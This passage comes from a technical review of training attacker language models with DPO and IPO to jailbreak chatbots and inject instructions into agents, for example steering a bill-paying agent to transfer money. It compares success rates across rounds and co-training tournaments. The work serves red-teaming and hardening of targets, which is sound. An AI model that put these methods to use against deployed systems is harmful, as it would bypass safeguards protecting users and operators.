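where h = log[π(w | g) / π_ref(w | g)] − log[π(l | g) / π_ref(l | g)]. This h is the DPO margin without the factor β. The DPO loss always falls as h grows, whereas IPO sets a target for h and penalises the attacker for missing it in either direction.

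The worked pair from the previous section shows the difference. With β at 0.1, the target for h is 5.

| State of the attacker | h | DPO loss | IPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0.693 | 25 |
| Winner up, loser down | 8 | 0.371 | 9 |
| Both down | 10 | 0.313 | 25 |
| Moved the wrong way | −5 | 0.974 | 100 |

The state in which both attacks have become less likely is the best one under DPO, but no better than not training at all under IPO. Both attacks could still lose probability under IPO while h settles at 5, but IPO removes the incentive to keep widening the gap.

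Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, derived IPO from an objective that covers both methods. In this report's notation, the attacker maximises

average of Ψ(P(a beats a′)) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where a comes from the attacker in training, a′ comes from whichever model wrote the data, and Ψ is a function that never decreases. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO corresponds to Ψ(q) = log[q / (1 − q)]. Raising an attack's chance of winning from 50% to 60% is then worth 0.41, raising it from 99% to 99.9% is worth 2.31, and a certain win is worth infinitely much. When one attack always beats another, the optimal attacker never writes the loser, however large β is.

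Researchers usually compare two attacks only once, so in the data the winner beats the loser every time. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) warns that DPO can then produce a model that always gives the same output, which for an attack model would be complete mode collapse.

IPO uses Ψ(q) = q, so a guaranteed win counts as only 1 and the penalty still has an effect. At the optimum, h equals the difference between the two attacks' average chances of winning, divided by β. Those chances are unknown, so the loss replaces their difference with the recorded verdict, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Counting each pair in both orders gives the terms (h − 1/β)² and h². Their average is (h − 1/(2β))² plus a constant, which explains the 2 in the loss.

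The target for h is relative to the reference model, and *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that it may be too small to reverse that model's ranking. In the worked pair, the reference model scores the loser 2 higher than the winner. With β at 0.5, the target for h is 1, so the loss reaches zero while the attacker still scores the loser 1 higher. Hardy and colleagues set β to 0.01, which raises the target to 50 and lets the attacker move much further from the reference model.

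Their reason for preferring IPO, that their reward has several parts, is not convincing, because the parts add up to one number, which could rank results for DPO just as well. A better argument for IPO is that a computed reward always ranks the same two results the same way, and DPO's penalty is weakest when preferences are that certain. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested this advantage only on small artificial problems, not on language models.

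### What ASTPrompter found

The trained attacker got GPT-2 to produce text with a toxicity score above 0.5 in 33.3% of cases, compared with 2.7% for the untrained attacker, 11.4% for an attacker trained by imitation, and 4.3% for a set of human-written attacks. Its prompts were about as natural as the untrained attacker's, with a log-perplexity of 3.10 compared with 3.08 (lower means the text is more predictable to the target).

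Rewarding natural prompts lowered the attacker's success rate, however. When Hardy and colleagues removed the likelihood term, the success rate rose to 74.9% and the log-perplexity to 3.97. When they removed the reward for the combined toxicity of attack and response, success fell to 4.5%. Apparently, the attacker had to be rewarded for its own toxicity to learn to provoke toxic responses. Attack and response together were toxic in 85.9% of cases, so the combined figure would greatly overstate how often the target produced toxic text.

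The method worked less well on Llama-3.1 8B. An attacker trained against that model drew toxic text 8.0% of the time, up from 2.2% without training, but imitation reached 14.0% and the human-written prompts reached 9.0%. A GPT-2 attacker trained only against GPT-2 drew toxic text from Llama 45.4% of the time, though its prompts were far less natural. Each result comes from a single training run, so the differences could be partly due to chance.

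The paper seems to have grown between versions, since its abstract mentions only GPT-2 and GPT-2 XL as targets, while its results also cover TinyLlama and Llama-3.1 8B. The results look less favourable across the full set of targets than in the abstract alone.

### Partial credit for attacks on agents

An attack on an agent may have to work over many steps. In Zhu and Yang's experiments, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, such as paying a bill, and the attacker controls one piece of text that the agent may read along the way. The attacker might want the agent to transfer money to a different account. For each goal, Zhu and Yang have a reference list of the tool calls that would achieve it. An attack's score is the share of that list that the agent completes in order, counting from the start and ignoring other calls in between. If the agent makes the first three of four calls, the attack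 scores 0.75.

An untrained attacker wrote ten attacks for every combination of user task, goal and strategy in the training set, 33,540 in total. A pair of attacks was kept only if their scores differed by at least 0.1, so that near-ties would not add noise. On a list of ten calls or fewer, though, any two different scores are at least 0.1 apart, so the rule removes only exact ties. Of about 151,000 possible pairs, 16,143 went into training.

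They also multiply each pair's DPO loss by the difference in scores:

loss = −(score of w − score of l) · log σ(margin)

A complete success paired with a complete failure therefore counts four times as much as a pair that differs by one step out of four.

The score includes some unearned credit, because the user's own task may involve the same tools as the attack. One bare template never achieved its goal in Slack but still scored 24.0% on average. Comparing attacks within the same user task reduces this problem, since both attacks tend to get the same unearned credit. The score can also miss successes. In the Travel environment, the attacker RL-Hammer achieved its goal 19.0% of the time but had an average progress score of only 11.9%, so some of its successes must have taken a route that wasn't on the list.

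Zhu and Yang then tested the attackers on 141 held-out combinations of user task and goal. The target was Qwen3-4B and the attacker was based on Qwen3.5-9B. The figures are averages over four environments.

| Attacker | Success rate | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed template | 21.3% | 33.7% |
| Untrained attacker | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Trained to imitate successful attacks | 26.7% | 34.4% |
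| AdvAgent, an earlier automated method | 34.9% | 41.9% |
| DPO on yes-or-no verdicts | 37.0% | 41.0% |
| DPO on progress scores, weighted | 41.8% | 46.6% |

Without the weights, DPO on progress scores, which give partial credit, raised the progress score to 42.6%, but its success rate stayed below that of DPO on yes-or-no verdicts. The unweighted scores counted one extra early step as much as a completed attack, so the attacker may have become better at starting attacks than at finishing them.

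The averages somewhat overstate the method's success because they count each environment equally, although Slack has 16 test cases and Workspace has 82. Weighted by number of cases, the success rate is 29.0%, against 24.9% for AdvAgent. The test also measures a fairly modest kind of generalisation. Slack has only five malicious goals, so its test cases almost certainly combine goals from training with different user tasks. And because all the pairs came from the untrained attacker, the study covers only one round of training and doesn't show whether a second would help.

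### Fresh pairs or old ones?

Old pairs can be reused without running the target or the judge again. Online DPO creates new pairs before every update, so it has to run both each time. In the version that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes, a reward model picks the best and worst of several new outputs to form each pair.

Which part of the old data goes stale depends on which model has changed. If only the attacker has changed, the old verdicts are still right but may be about prompts it no longer writes. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this mismatch as a cause of ineffective learning. The update teaches the attacker to separate two prompts it is unlikely to write, while the prompts it now tends to write go unjudged.

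If the target has changed, the old verdicts may be wrong. Diao and colleagues' initial attacker did so much worse against the hardened target that no more than about 6% of its old winning prompts would still win. Training on the old pairs would teach the attacker to exploit weaknesses that developers had already fixed. Developers could rescore the old prompts against the new target. This would save only the work of writing new prompts, but it would also show whether an old weakness had come back.

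How often developers can refresh the pairs depends largely on how much compute the scoring signal takes. Wang and colleagues scored 8,192 new rewrites in each of 30 iterations, and a whole experiment took about eight hours on a few GPUs. This was feasible because the target only had to assign probabilities to existing responses. Zhu and Yang had to run an agent through a full task for each of their 33,540 attacks, and they did this once. When the target is an agent, refreshing the pairs before every update would take a lot of compute, so it makes more sense to update the attacker many times on each batch. Lanchantin and colleagues did this with chatbots and lost little performance.

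## Do more rounds help against a target that does not change?

More rounds help up to a point. The main evidence comes from Li and colleagues, who ran up to 15 rounds of DPO against a fixed copy of Llama-3.1 8B. Their attackers performed best somewhere between the fourth and tenth rounds. Training for too long could make an attacker much worse, to the point of writing gibberish.

### How the attacker was trained

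The attacker and the target both started as Llama-3.1 8B, and only the attacker changed. In the jailbreaking experiments, the attacker had to get the target to write a specific piece of text, called the goal. The goals came from AdvBench, a public benchmark with two parts. The first part, harmful strings, contains sentences such as threats, and an attack succeeds only if the target reproduces the sentence exactly. The second part, harmful behaviours, contains requests that the target should refuse. For these, the goal is the opening of a compliant response ("Sure, here is" followed by the subject of the request), and the target has to continue past it.

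Li and colleagues first trained the attacker by imitation, teaching it to predict a prompt from the target's response. They collected the training data by giving the target 110,163 opening messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and recording its responses. This is easier than starting with a response and searching for a prompt that leads to it. The attacker learned to write prompts on the right topic, but could not reliably get an exact response.

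The DPO rounds used 5,000 goals. In each round, the attacker wrote several prompts per goal, and the prompt that made the target more likely to produce the goal text became the winner. For harmful behaviours, a Llama-3.1 8B judge also rated the target's response from 1 to 10, because a target can start with "Sure" and then write something harmless. After each update, the new attacker became the reference model for the next round. Li and colleagues kept the attacker from the round with the best score. The whole experiment ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

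Scoring by probability was important in the early rounds. Before DPO, the attacker almost never got the target to write a harmful string, so yes-or-no verdicts would have produced almost no preference pairs.

### Results before and after DPO

Li and colleagues tested the attacker on the two kinds of AdvBench goal and on two looser kinds, hallucination and aberrant behaviour. The attacker had to get the target to support a common misconception for hallucination goals, and to show a symptom from a psychiatric manual for aberrant-behaviour goals. All the success rates are best-of-25.

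| Type of goal | Number of test goals | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful strings | 574 | 2.6% | 98.8% |
| Harmful behaviours | 50 | 42% | 98% |
| Hallucinations | 3,600 | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Aberrant behaviours | 3,804 | 75.5% | 80.6% |

The attacker's successes on harmful strings rose from about 15 to about 567. On harmful behaviours, they rose from 21 to 49 out of 50, though the final figure is 100% elsewhere in the paper, which is one more task.

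These gains are very large, but the result on strings is less alarming because the attacker had learned to include the harmful sentence in its prompt and tell the target to repeat it. A target that repeats a threat this way has broken its rules, but it has given the user no new information.

Harmful behaviours are a better test because the target has to supply the content. In the paper's example, the attacker used role-play both before and after DPO. The main change was that the later prompt also dictated the response's opening words. The attacker was trained to raise the probability of those words, so it had learned to do exactly what the score measured. A separate grader based on GPT-4 decided whether the responses were harmful, and Li and colleagues note that it sometimes counts harmless responses as successes.

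The test goals were also very similar to the training goals. Li and colleagues made the 5,000 training goals by repeatedly showing a language model three random examples from the test set and asking for more like them. The results therefore show how well the attacker handles requests like those it trained on, and it might do worse on other kinds.

### What happened from round to round

Li and colleagues found that, on harmful strings, the target's log-probability for the goal text rose over several rounds. They say several rounds were needed because the attacker had practised imitation on ordinary responses, which differ from harmful strings.

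An easier experiment supports this explanation. Its goals were ordinary web-style text, similar to the million examples the attacker had already imitated. A single round of DPO raised the average log-probability from −1.229 to −0.922.

After too many rounds on harmful strings, the score could fall sharply, and the attacker produced gibberish. Li and colleagues think this probably happened because the attacker's prompts had become too similar to make good training data.

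When all the prompts for a goal are nearly the same, the winner may beat the loser only because of a stray word. Pairs this similar are also the most prone to likelihood displacement, which can move probability to text that nobody scored. Li and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened to their attacker, but gibberish is the kind of result it would produce.

Resetting the reference model also encourages the prompts to become similar, because each round applies the reward again. Suppose β is 1 and two prompts start out equally likely, but one gets the target to write the goal text with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. The ideal attacker would write the better prompt 1.5 times as often as the other after one round, and about 438 times as often after 15. Real training doesn't reach the ideal attacker in every round, but it moves in the same direction.

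The attacker's output became less varied. Li and colleagues measure variety by entropy, which is higher when the attacker spreads its probability over more prompts. On harmful strings, entropy fell from 0.354 before DPO to 0.107 after it. In the easier experiment, one round cut it from 0.897 to 0.400. On harmful behaviours it fell only from 0.333 to 0.299, so a large rise in success doesn't always come with a large loss of variety.

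One of Li and colleagues' settings may have made the problem worse. When the attacker wrote prompts for DPO, they made its word choice less random than usual, because this reduced the number of unwanted characters. But less random word choice also produces less varied prompts, and these prompts were the training data for the next update.

Most of the attacker's strategy seems to have been in place very early. Li and colleagues extended the method to penalise strategies the attacker had already used, and for this they needed fairly varied examples of each strategy. They took the examples from round two of 15, because prompts in that round tended to use much the same strategy as later ones but with more variety. The later rounds apparently made an existing strategy more reliable and added few new ones.

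### Which round was best, and whether a small attacker can keep up

Li and colleagues also trained an attacker based on Llama-3.2 1B, which has about an eighth as many parameters as the target. The table shows the round they kept for each attacker.

| Attacker | Goals | Round kept | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Harmful strings | 4 | 99% |
| 1B | Harmful strings | 10 | 100% |
| 8B | Harmful behaviours | 7 | 100% |
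| 1B | Harmful behaviours | 7 | 84% |

The small attacker matched the large one on harmful strings, though it took ten rounds instead of four. Extra rounds might make up for a smaller model, but with only one run per setting, the result could also be chance. The task is also easy for a small model, since it only has to learn to ask for repetition.

On harmful behaviours, the small attacker succeeded on 42 of the 50 tasks. With its prompts, the average log-probability of the goal text was −0.0019, so the target was almost certain to begin with the compliant opening. This part of the score could barely improve, even though eight tasks still failed. More rounds would help with those tasks only if the harmfulness judge still rated better prompts above worse ones.

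The best round ranged from the fourth to the tenth, so no fixed number of rounds would have suited all four attackers. Developers have to test the attacker after each round and keep the earlier versions. They should also choose the best round using different goals from those in the final test, because the highest of 15 scores is partly due to luck.

### Smaller gains on looser goals

The attacker improved much less at eliciting hallucinations and aberrant behaviours, partly because it was already succeeding on most of these goals after imitation alone, given 25 attempts. The misconceptions included the belief that bulls charge at capes because the colour red angers them, and a leading question can be enough to get a model to agree with such a claim.

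The judge's average score shows a clearer gain than the success rate. This score is the log-probability that the judge assigns to the target having met the goal. For aberrant behaviours it rose from −1.226 to −0.802, which corresponds to a rise in the typical probability from about 29% to 45%. For hallucinations, the typical probability rose from about 5% to 7%. DPO made individual attempts better, but the best-of-25 rate understates this improvement because many goals needed only one good attempt.

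These goals also needed a different method, because many responses could meet them. Li and colleagues split the task between two models. The first wrote a response that would meet the goal, and the second wrote a prompt to make the target give that response. They trained both models with imitation, then with DPO.

Li and colleagues had first tried a simpler, one-stage approach, in which they trained one model to write prompts and scored the target's actual responses with the judge. On a separate set of goals made from ordinary chatbot conversations, DPO did not improve this version's average score, which was −1.13 both before and after. The two-stage version reached −0.70, slightly better than the −0.77 of the original prompts used to make the goals.

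The paper doesn't explain why the one-stage version failed. A likely reason is that the attack affects the judge's score only through the target's response. The two-stage version splits this into two easier problems. The judge scores the first model's text directly, and the second model gets a precise score for how close the target is to writing a particular response. Whatever the reason, the result shows that running DPO against a fixed target doesn't guarantee improvement.

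### Attacks on models outside training

Li and colleagues also tried the attacks on models that the attacker had never trained against. For each goal, they used the best of 25 attacks from the attacker trained on Llama-3.1 8B. The "UltraChat start" column shows results for an attacker that began by imitating UltraChat, a set of computer-generated conversations, instead of WildChat.

| Model under attack | Harmful behaviours | Harmful behaviours, UltraChat start | Harmful strings |
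|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, the training target | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| Llama-3.3 70B-Turbo | 98% | 88% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the system prompt | 28% | 0% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o, attack in the user's message | 16% | 8% | 9.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 0% | 11.9% |

The attacks worked almost as well on a much larger model from the same family, but far less well on models from other companies. An attacker trained against one target evidently learns a lot that is specific to that target or related models.

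Li and colleagues compared UltraChat with WildChat because WildChat includes jailbreaks written by real users. Starting from UltraChat did not change the success rate against the training target, but it reduced success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 13 of 50 tasks to none. This suggests that most of the attacks that worked on models from different companies drew on human ideas in the WildChat data, and that DPO on a single target did not rediscover those ideas.

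The paper doesn't give transfer rates for the attacker before DPO, so we can't tell whether the DPO rounds made its attacks work better on other models or specialised them to Llama. A developer who wants to use an attacker on several models could find out by testing each round's attacker on a model that wasn't used in training.

These figures describe models from 2024, and some newer ones are much harder to attack. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested four frontier models under the same conditions. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak (one that works across many requests) for either model at an estimated cost below $14,000. It broke Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each. FAR.AI used different attacks and tests, so its results can't be compared directly with the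 transfer rates, but they make it unlikely that a few rounds against an 8-billion-parameter model would break the strongest current models.

### Other attackers trained against fixed targets

Several of the researchers behind the Llama experiments worked at Transluce, a non-profit research lab that later moved to reinforcement learning. A summary on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page describes agents that Transluce trained to write realistic prompts against open-weight models, including Llama 4 and Qwen 2.5, and a way to estimate how often a rare behaviour occurs. Rarity is a problem for this kind of training. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (Burzyński, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker has little to learn from when the target refuses nearly everything and almost every attempt scores zero. DPO with a yes-or-no judge has the same problem.

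The method in *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling* (Cao, Miao and colleagues, 2025) can produce preference pairs for a goal even when every attempt fails, and it doesn't require the target's probabilities. The attacker rewrites prompts so that an image generator produces forbidden images. In each round, it writes several versions of each prompt, sends them to the generator, and learns from the results with DPO. A version that produces a forbidden image ranks above one that fails. When two versions both produce permitted images, a scoring model ranks them by how close they came to the forbidden content and how well they kept the rest of the scene.

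A permitted image is not assumed to be better than a refusal, because a refusal from the generator's filter suggests that the image may have contained forbidden content. On three commercial services, including DALL-E 3, the attacker succeeded at least twice as often as other methods. Repeated DPO can therefore work through an ordinary commercial interface, but the comparison covers only the final attacker, so it doesn't measure how much each round contributed.

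Attacks on web agents provide even less evidence about whether more rounds help. In *AdvAgent*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker to hide instructions in web pages, and it hijacked an agent based on GPT-4V in 97.5% of tests. But they ran only a single round, collecting the attacks once, before training, and then doing one stage of imitation and one of DPO.

*TROJail* (2025) lists earlier multi-turn attackers that learn from preferences or from their own successful attempts. It notes that crediting the right message for the final outcome is still difficult.

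The clearest round-by-round result for multi-turn attacks comes from *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which trains attackers by imitation. The attackers write conversations of two to six turns, and several fixed targets respond. Attacks that work on enough targets go into the training data, and another model rewrites those that work on some targets but not enough. The attackers then train on the enlarged collection and try again on the goals they haven't yet achieved. With a Llama-3.1 attacker and a Qwen2.5 target, the success rate rose in every round and passed 50% within five rounds.

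Song and colleagues report no reversal like the one on harmful strings, although five rounds may be too few to see one. Their training data also stayed more varied. They started with 2,201 attacks from existing collections and kept these as they added new ones, whereas Li and colleagues' attacker learned in each round only from prompts it had just written.

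## Do more rounds help when the target is trained too?

When the target is trained too, more rounds can still make the attacker stronger, but its success rate may still fall. Diao and colleagues ran the same three-round method on two families of models. The final attacker succeeded against the final target 74.0% of the time with Llama but only 1.1% of the time with Qwen, even though the Qwen attacker had also improved.

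### What a changing target hides

Co-training means updating the attacker and the target in the same process, each against the other. A falling attack success rate (ASR) may then only mean that the target is improving faster than the attacker. The ASR may also stay steady while both improve.

*CoDeL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) separated the effects of the attacker and the target by freezing one at a time. Its attacker plants instructions in text that an AI agent will read. Instead of using DPO, it searches a tree of possible attacks and records which branches have worked. The ASR fell from 29.4% to 3.2% when both sides changed over ten rounds, but rose from 27.3% to 66.2% when only the attacker changed. The search could find better attacks, but the target's progress hid this in the joint run. However, the attacker in the frozen-target run had adapted to a different opponent, so its 66.2%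 doesn't measure how strong the co-trained attacker was.

People who evolve competing computer programs faced this problem, called the Red Queen effect, long before language models. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) traces the name to *Through the Looking-Glass*, where Alice must keep running to stay in the same place. The usual remedy is a master tournament, which tests each generation against opponents from earlier and later generations.

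A tournament can also reveal cycling. *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing* (2015) describes how competing populations can rotate through strategies that beat the current opponent without improving in the long run. An attacker might drop role-play once the target learns to refuse it, then return to it after the target stops refusing. In a table of attackers against targets, cycling would show up as a later attacker doing worse than an earlier one against some old target.

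*The Web Doesn't Sit Still* (2026), which studies attacks on AI search agents, combines several of these checks. It lets the attacks change against a fixed defence, reruns later attacks with no defence, and tests the attacker from each of three rounds against the defender from each round. Against all three defenders, the round-three attacker lowered the agent's accuracy more than the round-one attacker did.

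### How Diao and colleagues trained both models

Diao and colleagues published an early and unusually complete tournament for a DPO-trained attacker. Each round uses 5,000 seed prompts of 14 types: nine styles of attack, such as role-play, and five areas of risk, such as privacy.

Diao and colleagues built the target from the base version of Llama-3-8B because Meta's chat version already had strong safety training. They used about 101,000 ordinary examples, screened for harmful content, to teach the base model to follow instructions.

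Each batch of attacks supplies about 4,800 pairs for the attacker and 2,000 safety pairs for the target. In each safety pair, the preferred response is safe and the rejected one is an unsafe response to the same attack. To keep the target useful, Diao and colleagues mix the safety pairs with 7,000 pairs of general data in round one and 14,000 in each later round. They train each model for one pass over its data, with its own previous version as the reference model.

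Because both updates use the same batch, the new attacker has trained only on results against the old target, and the new target has trained only on the old attacker's prompts. The new attacker first attacks the new target in the next round. After the last round, it does so only in the evaluation.

### Every attacker against every target

In the table, R0 is the attacker before any DPO, and R1 to R3 are the attackers after one, two and three rounds. T0 to T3 are the corresponding targets. Each figure is the share of the target's responses that were unsafe, with no best-of-k scoring.

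| Attacker | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 54.9% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 3.1% |
| R1 | 88.2% | 59.0% | 14.6% | 7.1% |
| R2 | 91.3% | 90.6% | 51.5% | 24.9% |
| R3 | 95.2% | 97.1% | 92.9% | 74.0% |

Each column, read from top to bottom, shows the attacker's progress against a fixed target. Against T0, the four attackers have ASRs of 54.9%, 88.2%, 91.3% and 95.2%, which looks like a plateau after one round. Against T3, the same attackers have ASRs of 3.1%, 7.1%, 24.9% and 74.0%, which looks like acceleration.

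Part of the difference arises because an attacker that already succeeds 88.2% of the time has little room to improve. We can allow for this by comparing odds, the number of successes per failure. Against T0, R2's odds are 10.5 and R3's are 19.7, which is 1.9 times as high. The next table gives this factor for every update and target.

| Attacker's update | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
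| R0 to R1 | 6.1 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| R1 to R2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 4.4 |
| R2 to R3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 12.4 | 8.6 |

The plateau and the acceleration both remain, so the ceiling at 100% doesn't fully explain them. Each update helped most against the target the attacker had just trained on or the one that came next. For example, the third update, which trained the attacker on results against T2, multiplied its odds of success by 12.4 against T2 but by only 1.9 against T0. The attacker was mostly learning to get past the defences the target had at the time.

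On the diagonal of the first table, where attacker and target come from the same round, the ASR goes from 54.9% to 59.0%, then 51.5%, then 74.0%. It changed little in the first two rounds, although both models changed a great deal. In round two, updating the attacker raised the ASR against T1 from 59.0% to 90.6%, and updating the target then lowered it to 51.5%. In round three, updating the attacker raised the ASR from 51.5% to 92.9%, but updating the target lowered it only to 74.0%.

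Each row shows how one attacker's success rate changes as the target is hardened. R0's rate falls from 54.9% to 3.1%, which makes the final target look very safe, but the target had learned to resist the kinds of attack it had seen. The first two rounds of hardening gave almost no protection against R3, the final attacker, whose success rate went from 95.2% to 97.1% and then 92.9%. It fell to 74.0% after the third round.

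Every column rises from top to bottom, so there is no sign of cycling. The target also stayed useful as it became safer. Its score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, rose slightly from 7.09 to 7.45.

Separate rounds also helped the target more than a single training session did. When Diao and colleagues trained T0 once on the data from all three rounds, it gave unsafe responses to 26.8% of a fixed set of test prompts, compared with 7.0% for T3.

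### A different winner with a smaller model

Diao and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-3B as both attacker and target.

| Attacker | T0 | T1 | T2 | T3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | 32.9% | 18.2% | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| R1 | 51.4% | 25.9% | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| R2 | 55.6% | 29.8% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| R3 | 57.0% | 33.5% | 7.2% | 1.1% |

They describe these results as consistent with the Llama ones, which is true in that the attacker improved against the original target and the target improved against every attacker. But this time the target's gains far outweighed the attacker's. When attacker and target came from the same round, the ASR fell from 32.9% to 25.9%, 6.1% and 1.1%. The attacker's ASR against T0 still rose from 32.9% to 57.0%, an improvement that the same-round figures don't show.

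After round one, the Qwen attacker's updates did little even against the target it had just trained on. The round-two update raised its ASR against T1 from 25.9% to 29.8%, and the round-three update raised it against T2 from 6.1% to 7.2%. In round three, the cause may have been a shortage of successful attacks, because each training pair needs a winner and a loser from the same seed. That explains round two less well, since about a quarter of the responses were unsafe. The smaller model may have been worse at finding new attacks. Diao and colleagues don't report how many pairs the attacker trained on.

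When the target is trained too, whether more rounds help depends largely on how fast the attacker learns relative to the target. If the target learns faster, developers could give the attacker several updates for each update of the target.

### Attacks on models outside training

Diao and colleagues also tested the Llama attackers on five models that weren't used in training. These models stayed the same throughout, so the rising success rates can't be due to changes in the target.

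| Model under attack | R0 | R1 | R2 | R3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 16.0% | 31.0% | 35.2% | 66.0% |
| Llama3-70B | 6.0% | 21.1% | 21.7% | 56.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 2.6% | 11.0% | 12.9% | 17.7% |
| Qwen1.5-110B | 18.3% | 37.0% | 53.3% | 86.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 83.4% | 92.6% | 97.2% |

On GPT-4 and Llama3-70B, the second round added little, but the third added a lot. If Diao and colleagues had run only two rounds and tested only on these two models, they might have concluded that the attacker had stopped improving. Mistral-7B, which was easy to attack from the start, shows the same early rise and plateau as T0. A plateau against an easy target is therefore weak evidence that further rounds would not help.

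The third round may have helped so much because T2 was much harder to attack than the earlier targets, so attacks that worked on it were more likely to work on other well-defended models. To test this, researchers could train an attacker for three rounds against an unchanging T0 and try it on the same five models. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from updating the target and how much from training the attacker for longer.

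Llama3-8B, Meta's own chat model, was the hardest to attack. R3 succeeded against it 17.7% of the time, compared with 74.0% against T3, which came from the same base model. Both models had scored similarly on the fixed test prompts. R3 succeeded more often than five existing collections of jailbreaks on the other four models, but on Llama3-8B, HarmBench's prompts succeeded more often than R3, at 27.5%.

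### Did the attacks stay varied?

Diao and colleagues measured variety by turning each prompt into a vector and averaging the cosine similarity between prompts. From R0 to R3, the average similarity between the attacker's prompts and the examples it first trained on fell from 0.412 to 0.346, while their similarity to the crowdworkers' attacks that Ganguli and colleagues collected rose from 0.377 to 0.452.

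These figures show that the attacker moved away from its starting examples, but an attacker that wrote one new prompt over and over could do that too. A further test compared R0's prompts with a pool of prompts from R0 to R3:

| Prompts compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| R0 with R0 | 0.419 |
| R0 with the pool | 0.390 |
| The pool with itself | 0.468 |

The pool's prompts are more alike than R0's alone, which is hard to reconcile with Diao and colleagues' conclusion that the variety comes mainly from updating the attacker. If each attacker wrote a quarter of the pool, prompts from R1 to R3 have an average similarity of about 0.38 to R0's prompts and about 0.53 to one another. The later attackers found new attacks but seem to have varied them less. This is not complete mode collapse, since the crowdworkers' attacks are even more alike, with an average similarity of 0.61 to one another.

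In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) measured variety more directly by comparing several attacks on the same request. Tava trained the attacker with online reinforcement learning and the target with DPO, updating the attacker twice for every target update. Tava tested the attacker against a frozen copy of the original target, so that the target's progress couldn't affect the score.

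In three runs of 12 rounds each, the attacker's first-attempt success rate on 26 test requests rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. The attacks also became less varied, with the average distance between attacks on the same request falling by 37% to 39%. After four rounds, that distance had fallen by only 16% and 21% in two runs, and the attacks in the third had become more varied. This narrowing could easily go unnoticed in an experiment that stops after three rounds.

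### Co-training on whole conversations

In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker to spread an attack over several turns. They started with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small chatbot, and taught it to write out its thoughts about the conversation before each message. They first trained it to imitate the 100 least similar conversations from a set of 400. Of the numbers of examples they tested, 100 gave the best balance of harm and variety.

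Guo and colleagues then ran three rounds of co-training, with the attacker pursuing 600 goals per round in conversations of up to five turns. To make each preference pair, they took two alternative messages from the same point in a conversation, continued the conversation to the end from each, and chose the message that led to the higher reward. A message that looks harmless can therefore win by setting up a later failure, which Hardy and colleagues' turn-by-turn reward could not account for. But luck in the later turns can also decide which message wins.

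The attacker's reward combines a safety classifier's probability that the outcome is unsafe with a bonus for attacks that differ from others in meaning and wording. The attacker then learns through standard DPO, using a beta of 0.1 and its previous version as the reference model.

The target learns from a different loss. In the notation used for IPO, where h measures how far training has shifted the model towards the winner and away from the loser, this loss is

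loss = (β · h − [R(w) − R(l)])²

where R is the reward at the end of the conversation. IPO pushes β · h towards one half for every pair. This loss pushes it towards the actual difference in reward, so a narrow win changes the target less than a wide one. The target's reward covers helpfulness as well as safety, and each round includes 1,000 harmless prompts.

Guo and colleagues tested the attacker on 200 goals from AdvBench, which also supplied some of the training goals. GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. All six models in the table are the original versions, without co-training.

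| Model under attack | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64.5% | 68.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.5% | 66.5% |
| Claude 3.5 | 54.5% | 56.5% | 56.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 46.5% | 47.5% | 50.5% |
| Vicuna-7B | 51.0% | 58.5% | 64.0% |
| Zephyr-7B | 67.0% | 71.0% | 74.5% |
| Average | 58.1% | 61.1% | 63.9% |

The average rose by about three points per round, but almost none of the gain came from the two strongest models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. On each, the improvement from round one to round three was 1.5 points, or three goals out of 200, which could easily be chance. The largest gain was 13 points, on Vicuna-7B.

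These gains are much smaller than those Diao and colleagues found. But the table starts after round one and doesn't include the attacker before DPO, so it may leave out the largest improvement. The attacker may also have had less to gain, because its first training stage had already taught it several effective strategies.

The target improved much faster. The next table gives the final attacker's success rate against each version of the two targets.

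| Target | Before training | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 74.5% | 42.5% | 30.5% | 23.5% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50.5% | 32.0% | 27.5% | 24.0% |

Each line corresponds to the bottom row of Diao and colleagues' tournament, where R3's success rate barely moved until the last round. Here, one round of hardening cut the final attacker's success on Zephyr by 32 points, probably because this attacker changed so little between rounds that defences against its early attacks still worked on its later ones. Guo and colleagues don't report how often each earlier round's attacker succeeded against that round's target, so we can't track how the two fared against each other during training.

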